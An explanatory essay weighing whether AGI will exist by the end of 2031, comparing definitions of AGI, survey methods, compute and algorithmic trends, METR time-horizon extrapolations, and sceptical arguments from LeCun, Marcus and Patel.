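# Whether AGI Can Be Built Within Five Years, and How Expert Opinion on the Date Is Gathered

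## What is being predicted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be, or which people the system has to match. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters have all predicted when it will arrive, and their predictions, known in the field as timelines, are decades apart. The median expert in a spring survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) placed AGI around 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected it in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already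 declared in early September that it was here (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

Part of this gap is a real dispute about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Part comes from people using "AGI" for quite different thresholds, which is easier to clear up, and part from reducing a forecast to a single year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, and that even colleagues with the same evidence can make very different forecasts.

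The question is whether AGI will exist by the end of 2031, five years from December 2026. That end date is fixed, so someone who said "within five years" in 2023 was predicting for a different date, 2028.

Arguments about the five-year window rely heavily on the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of these now work as agents, carrying out a job over many steps with little direction from a person and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system.

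### Where the threshold lies

OpenAI's charter gives what is probably the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and reports that the company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it "most" is. "Most" could refer to jobs or to wages, and a system that could do every desk job but couldn't lift a box might meet the definition by one measure and not the other.

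High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a much stricter standard. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about it in 2022 and 2023, in surveys for the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that outperformed people at 99% of the remaining tasks would not qualify, nor would one that outperformed them at every task but cost twice as much as human workers.

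In an older survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI more loosely, for a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. That sounds closer to OpenAI's threshold than to Grace's. Sarma and colleagues mix up the two meanings at one point, when they attach the older wording to the results of the newer survey.

Grace and her co-authors also asked about the full automation of labour. They define an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour as fully automated when this is true of every occupation. In theory this is nearly the same event as HLMI, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Yet the 2023 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and her co-authors call the result surprising and say they do not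 know the cause.

Two definitions that look almost equivalent, one about "occupations" and one about "tasks", produced dates 69 years apart. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have assumed that the question about occupations required employers to actually adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from 80,000 Hours, suggests that people may not have been thinking about the questions very carefully. A careful definition evidently does not guarantee that respondents have it in mind when they answer.

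The fourth threshold draws more on psychology than on economics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard theory of human mental abilities. Each domain is measured with tests adapted from those for people and is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

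Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system cannot make up for missing one by excelling at another. A system that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician would still get only ten points for mathematics. In another respect the bar is low, because a well-educated adult need not be able to do surgery or draft a merger agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues say plainly that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, objects that the test does not specify whether a system may act only when prompted or must act on its own.

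LEAP's definition, used for the 2050 date, combines elements of the others. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale for no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | At what | Physical work | Cost limit |
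|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | Humans, not further specified | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | None |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Included | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Excluded | None |
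| AGI, LEAP | The 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times human labour |

These thresholds cannot be ranked from easy to hard. A system with poor long-term memory might do most paid work and fail the psychological test, while another might pass that test and be useless in an operating theatre. Two forecasts can differ by years just because one includes physical work. The forecasting platform Metaculus includes robotic abilities in its definition, which 80,000 Hours calls too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too lax, because it omits long projects and new scientific ideas. Hassabis's own definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", excludes physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises it for that omission,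 and also argues that human thinking is not general, so matching it is the wrong target. That may well be right about the word "general", but forecasters can still ask when machines will do what people do.

### Existing, being in use, and changing the economy

Even two people who agree on the threshold may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one. A capability exists as soon as a system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and working routines. Transformation begins when the capability has large-scale effects, for example on productivity, employment, or the balance of power between states.

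Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045. These predictions are compatible because the researcher is talking about the first stage and the economist about the third. Both will be right if a laboratory has the system in 2030 and firms then need fifteen years to reorganise around it. The two might give the same dates if asked about the same stage.

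A lag of fifteen years seems plausible, since there have been longer ones. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, according to the studies that Sarma and colleagues cite. They also give three reasons why AI might spread faster: companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. The user numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because opening a chatbot account takes a minute, whereas much of the delay with electricity came from redesigning factories to make good use of it. Only the third reason could shorten the lag much, and it depends on how capable the system is, which is in dispute.

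Definitions often specify the stage of development a system must reach. HLMI requires only the earliest stage, perhaps one before any system has been built. Grace and her co-authors told their respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption", and for the individual tasks elsewhere in the survey they explained that something is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in under a year if it chose to. On that reading, a machine can be feasible before anyone has built it. LEAP's AGI comes at a later stage. A company has to sell the system at a tolerable price, and the date is the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If a laboratory had such a system in 2031 but kept it to itself for legal or strategic reasons, it would not count.

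The question is whether AGI will exist by 2031, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 but very little change in working life by 2035 would answer yes.

### What a forecast looks like

A careful forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2038 and 90% by the end of 2070. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% includes the earlier 10%. Her median is 2038 because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. The tails are the stretches of low probability at either end, here the years through 2029 and after 2070.

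A headline that read "Forecaster expects AGI in 2038" would get her wrong. She thinks there is an even chance that 2038 will end without AGI. The chance she gives to 2038 itself, the single year, is only about 3 or 4%. Her spread is also badly lopsided: she needs nine years to get from 10% to 50%, and then another thirty-two to get from 50% to 90%. One time in ten, on her view, AGI comes after 2070 or does not come at all. (That last possibility is a good reason to quote medians. Nobody can take the average of a set of dates when one of them is "never".)

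Her chance of AGI by the end of 2031 must lie between 10% and 50%, and a straight line between her first two points puts it at about 19%. Grace and colleagues collected three points of this kind from each respondent and fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, through them. Such a curve would put her chance a few percentage points higher. She therefore gives AGI roughly a one in five chance of arriving within the window, even though her median date is seven years after it closes. Her median alone isn't enough to work this out, because another forecaster with the same median of 2038 might feel sure that the work will take most of the 2030s and give the window a 1% chance.

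For a group, "median" can mean the middle answer when everyone's 50% years are put in order. It can also mean the year in which the average of the respondents' whole probability curves reaches 50%. Grace and her co-authors used the second method to arrive at 2047. That date may match few individual forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, some respondents named dates in the next few years and others named dates hundreds of years away.

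Many forecasts are also conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat the number. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. LEAP's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An expert who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and, using the panel's spread of dates, a 50% chance only by the later 2050s.

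## The case for AGI by the end of 2031

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published one of the fullest arguments for an early date, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he revised in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, so physical work does not count. He argues in four steps that there is a serious chance, but not a certainty, of AGI by 2030.

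1. The inputs to AI, chiefly compute and research on algorithms, grow several times over each year and will probably keep doing so until at least 2028.
2. Growth in these inputs has reliably brought new abilities, including many that critics had said were out of reach.
3. Those abilities now include long tasks. Agents complete software jobs that take a skilled person hours, and the length of job they can manage doubles every few months.
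4. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which could keep progress going when the supply of chips and researchers runs short.

Much of this argument's appeal is that it works even if nobody knows how to build AGI. It requires the growth to last a few more years. It also requires some reason to think that a system good at long software tasks will be good at the rest of cognitive work, which is the harder requirement to meet.

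### Four ways of making models better

Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers, beginning with pretraining. Engineers feed text from the internet to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts missing words, and after each guess the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next guess slightly better. More compute allows more parameters and more text. The network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls by a fairly steady amount each time researchers multiply compute by a given factor. 80,000 Hours credits pretraining with most of the leap from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019 that could just about stay on topic for two paragraphs, to GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

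Pretraining still works. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the loss curve of the AI company Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. He released the curve in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and loss falls over time in both. According to 80,000 Hours, companies have recently scaled up pretraining more slowly because they found something with better returns.

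In reinforcement learning, researchers give a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer, let it write out its reasoning, and train it to favour the reasoning that led to the right answer. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because models made too many mistakes to produce successes worth rewarding. In 2024 OpenAI used this method on GPT-4o to produce o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the relevant field can mostly answer. GPT-4 had scored only slightly better than random guessing on the same questions.

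The growth of reinforcement learning counts against the case, because some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from an increase that companies cannot repeat. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could scale it up very quickly. It now uses most of training compute, so from here it can grow only as fast as the total.

The third driver, test-time compute, is the calculation a model does while answering a question. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer. The agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics this September wrote over 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) to do so, which 80,000 Hours equates to about a thousand years of human thought. Todd estimates that a customer who pays 100,000 times more for an answer gets one that would otherwise be available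 only two years later. A laboratory might therefore reach AGI long before it could meet the price limit in LEAP's definition.

Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which it plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan. Small error rates matter a great deal in a long loop. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish a 20-step job 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a useless agent useful, and many software engineers felt that this had happened with coding agents by early 2026.

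Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four drivers have kept working, and that progress has outpaced several of the projections he based on them in 2025. He also expects at least one new driver by 2030, since one has appeared every year or two. He is extrapolating from very few cases, though researchers do look for new methods when an old one starts to yield less.

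### What the growth in inputs comes to

Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era because companies spent more and chips improved, according to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours. Each year, researchers have also found ways to get the same performance with about a third of the compute. Multiplying the two gives a twelvefold yearly increase in what Todd calls effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year, which would make the yearly increase 24-fold.

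80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4 used about 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. The table shows how long another increase of that size would take if each rate held constant.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Product | Growth over five years | Years to a 300,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 250,000× | 5.1 |
| 4× | 6× | 24× | 8,000,000× | 4.0 |
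| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 1,800× | 8.4 |
| 1.5× | 6× | 9× | 59,000× | 5.7 |
| None | 3× | 3× | 240× | 11.5 |
| None | 6× | 6× | 7,800× | 7.0 |

If the historical trend continues, AI could make roughly one more leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 within the five-year window. If compute stopped growing, that leap would take until at least the end of 2033. Even that date is optimistic, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

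The table includes 1.5× rows because Todd expects compute to grow at about that rate after about 2028. AI chips already take up around half of the world's most advanced chip production. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. In a pessimistic case, that would allow 20% more chips a year, each about 30% more efficient, so compute would grow by roughly half each year. Electricity is also a constraint. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. The supply of capable researchers can't keep doubling every few years either.

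80,000 Hours concludes that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will be good enough to pay for its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress will slow. Someone who accepts this argument should think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2029 than in 2036, and should expect it much later if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2032.

Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training compute complicates the arithmetic. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. A note in Todd's essay implies about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so most of these models used less than five times GPT-4's compute. Fourfold annual growth would have raised compute to 64 times GPT-4's level in three years.

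This helps the case, since a shortage of chips matters less if better algorithms accounted for most of the progress. But it also makes the forecast harder to check, because outsiders can count chips and power stations, while they learn about a new algorithm only when a company chooses to disclose it. Kaplan adds that public estimates of training compute for Claude models have usually been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, the fourfold trend is too steep and the estimates of algorithmic progress, which depend on the same figures, are too low. He still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

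Earlier forecasts estimated the date more directly from compute. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and other biological yardsticks to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, and her median estimate was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also used a compute requirement, but added a feedback loop in which partly automated research speeds up further progress.

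Cotra had expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, but the threefold yearly gain in later data halves it in under eight months. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. 80,000 Hours now thinks that leading models may be passing the amount of compute it takes to "train" a human brain. If so, that amount is not sufficient for AGI, since these models are not AGI.

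### From three-hour tasks to a working year

Much of the recent argument relies on task length, which doesn't require anyone to compare a computer with a brain. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file by its name (three seconds) to speeding up a financial program (eight hours) and beyond. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

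p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task for a person and p is the chance that the model completes it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. The fitting procedure finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), if the logarithms are natural. With a β of 0.86, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

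A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

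Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Between those models, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this gap as a delay of two doublings between a model doing a task half the time and its successors doing it 80% of the time.

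Since 2024 the doubling time for task length has been closer to four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses 4 to 4.5 months in its forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models METR had measured by September could complete tasks of more than 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. Both measurements date from the spring.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from three hours to 2,000 is a 667-fold increase, or 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents would reach year-long tasks with 80% reliability in mid-2029, and if each takes seven months, they would get there in late 2031.

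Other starting points are possible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites an estimate that puts the best models' time horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours for 80% success. The estimate converts a broader index of benchmark scores into METR's units. Naam compares it with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company, where he finds a horizon 133 times shorter, or about twelve minutes.

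| Starting point | Hours | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 80%, spring 2026 | 3 | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| METR's tasks at 50%, spring 2026 | 16 or more | 7 or fewer | Autumn 2028 or sooner | Mid-2030 or sooner |
| Converted index at 80%, September 2026 | 26.7 | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
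| OpenAI's internal tasks at 80%, October 2026 | 0.2 | 13.3 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

Seven of the eight dates fall inside the window. The converted figure may be too high, since it is nine times METR's own spring reading. That would mean three doublings in about four months, far faster than the trend, so either models improved sharply over the summer or the conversion overstates their horizon. As for the twelve-minute figure, Naam reports that the internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend, yet both dates in that row assume that it will keep up.

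Todd also extrapolates revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. Frontier AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, and the total has been more than tripling annually. He guesses that systems earning $10 trillion a year, just under a tenth of world output, would have to be able to do most remote work. Revenue would reach that level around the end of 2030 if it tripled each year, or by mid-2029 at this year's 5.5-fold rate. Revenue is harder to game than benchmark scores, but the $10 trillion threshold is an order-of-magnitude guess, and revenue that is already large would have to grow another hundredfold to reach it.

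### Objections to the extrapolation

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and results that a program can mark, which is true of few jobs. The people whose times set the scale also started each task without prior context, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

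Defenders of the extrapolation usually concede that models perform worse on some other kinds of work, but argue that they improve there about as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with different starting points. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. If every field improves equally fast, a field that starts behind will reach the same level later. A field in which horizons are ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, or 13 months at the fast pace and 23 at the slow one.

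METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a hundredth of the three-hour reading, agents would reach year-long tasks in autumn 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 2035 if it doubles every seven. The reply about slopes can therefore support a forecast of AGI by the end of 2031 only if the fast trend continues and applies in nearly every field.

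In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest results, from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. But this was measured at only one date, which isn't enough to tell whether the ability is improving slowly or started late.

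Naam reports that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and 80% is a demanding threshold. If 15% of the jobs that staff give an agent are impossible as stated, the agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach it. Even so, these are real tasks at a company that wants its agents to succeed, and the result directly challenges the idea that agents improve as fast on messy work as on tidy work.

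A separate complaint is that METR has very few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those, so its estimates for the best models are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally and puts more weight on the fact that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

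The doubling time is much more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's better professionals tended to do the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

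Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not dispute the exponential growth, but they find that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the growth after it may have been easier because it fell within this range, which today's models are well past.

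No one knows what horizon would amount to AGI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered the 80% horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the fast pace, and rests on one forecaster's judgment.

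Cotra suspects that task length stops being a meaningful measure of difficulty somewhere beyond a few weeks of work, because a year-long project, unlike the debugging of one failing test, nearly always consists of smaller jobs that a team can share. If long projects could always be fully divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Going from 3 hours to 80 takes 4.7 doublings, which would be complete in late 2027 at the fast pace and early 2029 at the slow one. Cotra doubts that this approach will fully work, because someone has to keep the whole project in mind, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

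If year-long tasks are the right threshold for an automated coder, and agents reach them in mid-2029, two and a half years remain for everything else AGI requires. The forecasters whom 80,000 Hours cites expect the remaining work to take one to three years, largely because automated coders would speed up the rest of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that some acceleration has already begun, with recent progress at the company at roughly twice its earlier rate. But if horizons go back to doubling every seven months, the automated coder arrives only in late 2031, and AGI would have to follow within weeks to meet the 2031 date.

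## The case that AGI will take longer

Most people who expect AGI after 2031 accept that the trends are real but dispute where they lead. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's method will never produce human-level intelligence, however much compute companies use. Others think the method might work but expect data, electricity or money to run short first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even very capable AI would need decades to change the economy. These views don't depend on one another, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if LeCun is wrong.

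### What the method may lack

LeCun criticizes large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks inside every leading chatbot and agent. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, then left to start AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he raised about $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs. LeCun says LLMs are useful but lack a world model, meaning a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking the one whose predicted result best fits its goal. In an April lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no present agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions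 might be dangerous.

LeCun also argues that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes each fibre carries one byte per second, so the two eyes together have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes. He told anneliesgamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that this is about as much data as all the text used to train a modern LLM, and that a person would need some 400,000 years to read that text.

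The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that vision makes the difference. Children born blind take in far fewer bytes and still grow up intelligent, which suggests that the brain learns more from each byte or starts with more built in. Companies also no longer train models on text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards a model according to the results of its actions, which is at least a crude way for it to learn about consequences.

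LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). If someone balances a pen on its end and lets go, it's easy to predict that the pen will fall but not in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame will waste computation on the direction. In JEPA, one network compresses each frame into a list of numbers, and another predicts the next frame's list from the current one. Training penalises the gap between the predicted list and the real one, so the networks learn to leave out details that they can't predict. LeCun says he has worked on the problem for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten because he was predicting pixels. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from his circle in late May supported JEPA's goal but found current models still brittle.

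LeCun concedes that LLMs work well in coding and mathematics, where, he told anneliesgamble, manipulating symbols more or less is the reasoning. He thinks they will never be good enough for everyday matters that need common sense or planning. But AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics. If he is right on both counts, the models he regards as a dead end could still help researchers develop an alternative, and his 15 years of work may be a poor basis for estimating how long the next step will take.

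Some of Yann LeCun's more specific claims have held up poorly. In a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly the following year. In lectures in 2023, he argued that errors must accumulate in any system that writes one token at a time. If one token in a thousand takes the answer off course, and no later token can repair the damage, an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct only about 0.005% of the time. Yet reasoning models often get answers of that length right, so either the error rate is very low or models can correct their mistakes. The second explanation is probably more important, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for correcting its mistakes.

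LeCun now describes the reasoning that language models write out as a very inefficient way of forcing a text predictor to do something like search. This year's Millennium Prize solution used 100 billion tokens, which suggests that he is right about the inefficiency. The solution also shows that an inefficient search can succeed, at least where a program can check the answer.

In the April lecture he said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that the field is on a good path to human-level intelligence, but that the field won't have reached it. His forecast rules out AGI before spring 2031, and he clearly doesn't expect it later that year either. He has a commercial interest in being right, and anneliesgamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs. Company heads who predict AGI by 2030 also have an interest in being right.

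The clearest evidence against LeCun would be an LLM-based system that could learn an unfamiliar practical job about as fast as a person. This test fits his own standard, since *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, proposes measuring intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Robots are a long way from passing it. UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* puts their failure rate on real household tasks at nearly nine in ten. A mixed result is quite likely, though. Google DeepMind and Nvidia already build world models, and if one of them successfully combined a world model with an LLM, LeCun would be right that LLMs lack a necessary part, but AGI would arrive sooner than he expects.

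Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to examples like those they trained on and badly outside that range. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. It then copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, which a child who had grasped the rule "copy what you see" could copy. The network failed because it had never had to produce a 1 in the last position, and nothing it had learned about the other positions carried over.

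Today's models are vastly larger, and their training data covers so much that few questions fall clearly outside it. Still, their abilities are uneven in a way that fits Marcus's account. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports both a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a score of 50.1% on reading clocks, where people score 90.1%. But developers tend to fix such failures once somebody points them out, so Marcus's argument depends on new ones continuing to appear.

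Marcus thinks AGI is possible, but only with systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that recent models had improved partly because companies gave them symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and he took this as support for his view. The claim has some merit, since an agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages is more than a neural network. But if every success with a tool supports his view, that view no longer implies that AGI is far off, because companies add tools all the time.

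Marcus has made at least one prediction that could clearly be proved wrong. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality with little human help. Progress in software and mathematics is directly relevant to the first two tasks but hardly relevant to the third. If Marcus lost the bet in 2027, his objection would be seriously weakened four years before the end of the five-year period.

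A third technical objection is that models do not learn on the job. A model's parameters stay fixed after release, so although it can keep notes and reread them, it does not improve with practice as an employee does over six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing down instructions for the next student. He argues that no instructions would be good enough for this to work. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that further progress will have to come from agents that learn continually from the results of their actions.

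A rough estimate of this gap comes from METR's staff, who were 5 to 18 times faster on their own code than the outside contractors whose times the agents matched. Their experience was therefore equivalent to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in task length. Agents would make that up in 9 to 17 months if horizons double every four months, or in 16 to 29 months if they double every seven months. A delay of that length would complicate a forecast of AGI in 2029 and might invalidate a forecast of late 2031. The estimate assumes that a longer horizon can substitute for experience, which Patel would deny.

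Patel, one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines, estimated in June 2025 that there was an even chance by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That median falls about a year after the five-year window ends. About three-quarters of researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 said that scaling up the present method was unlikely to produce AGI.

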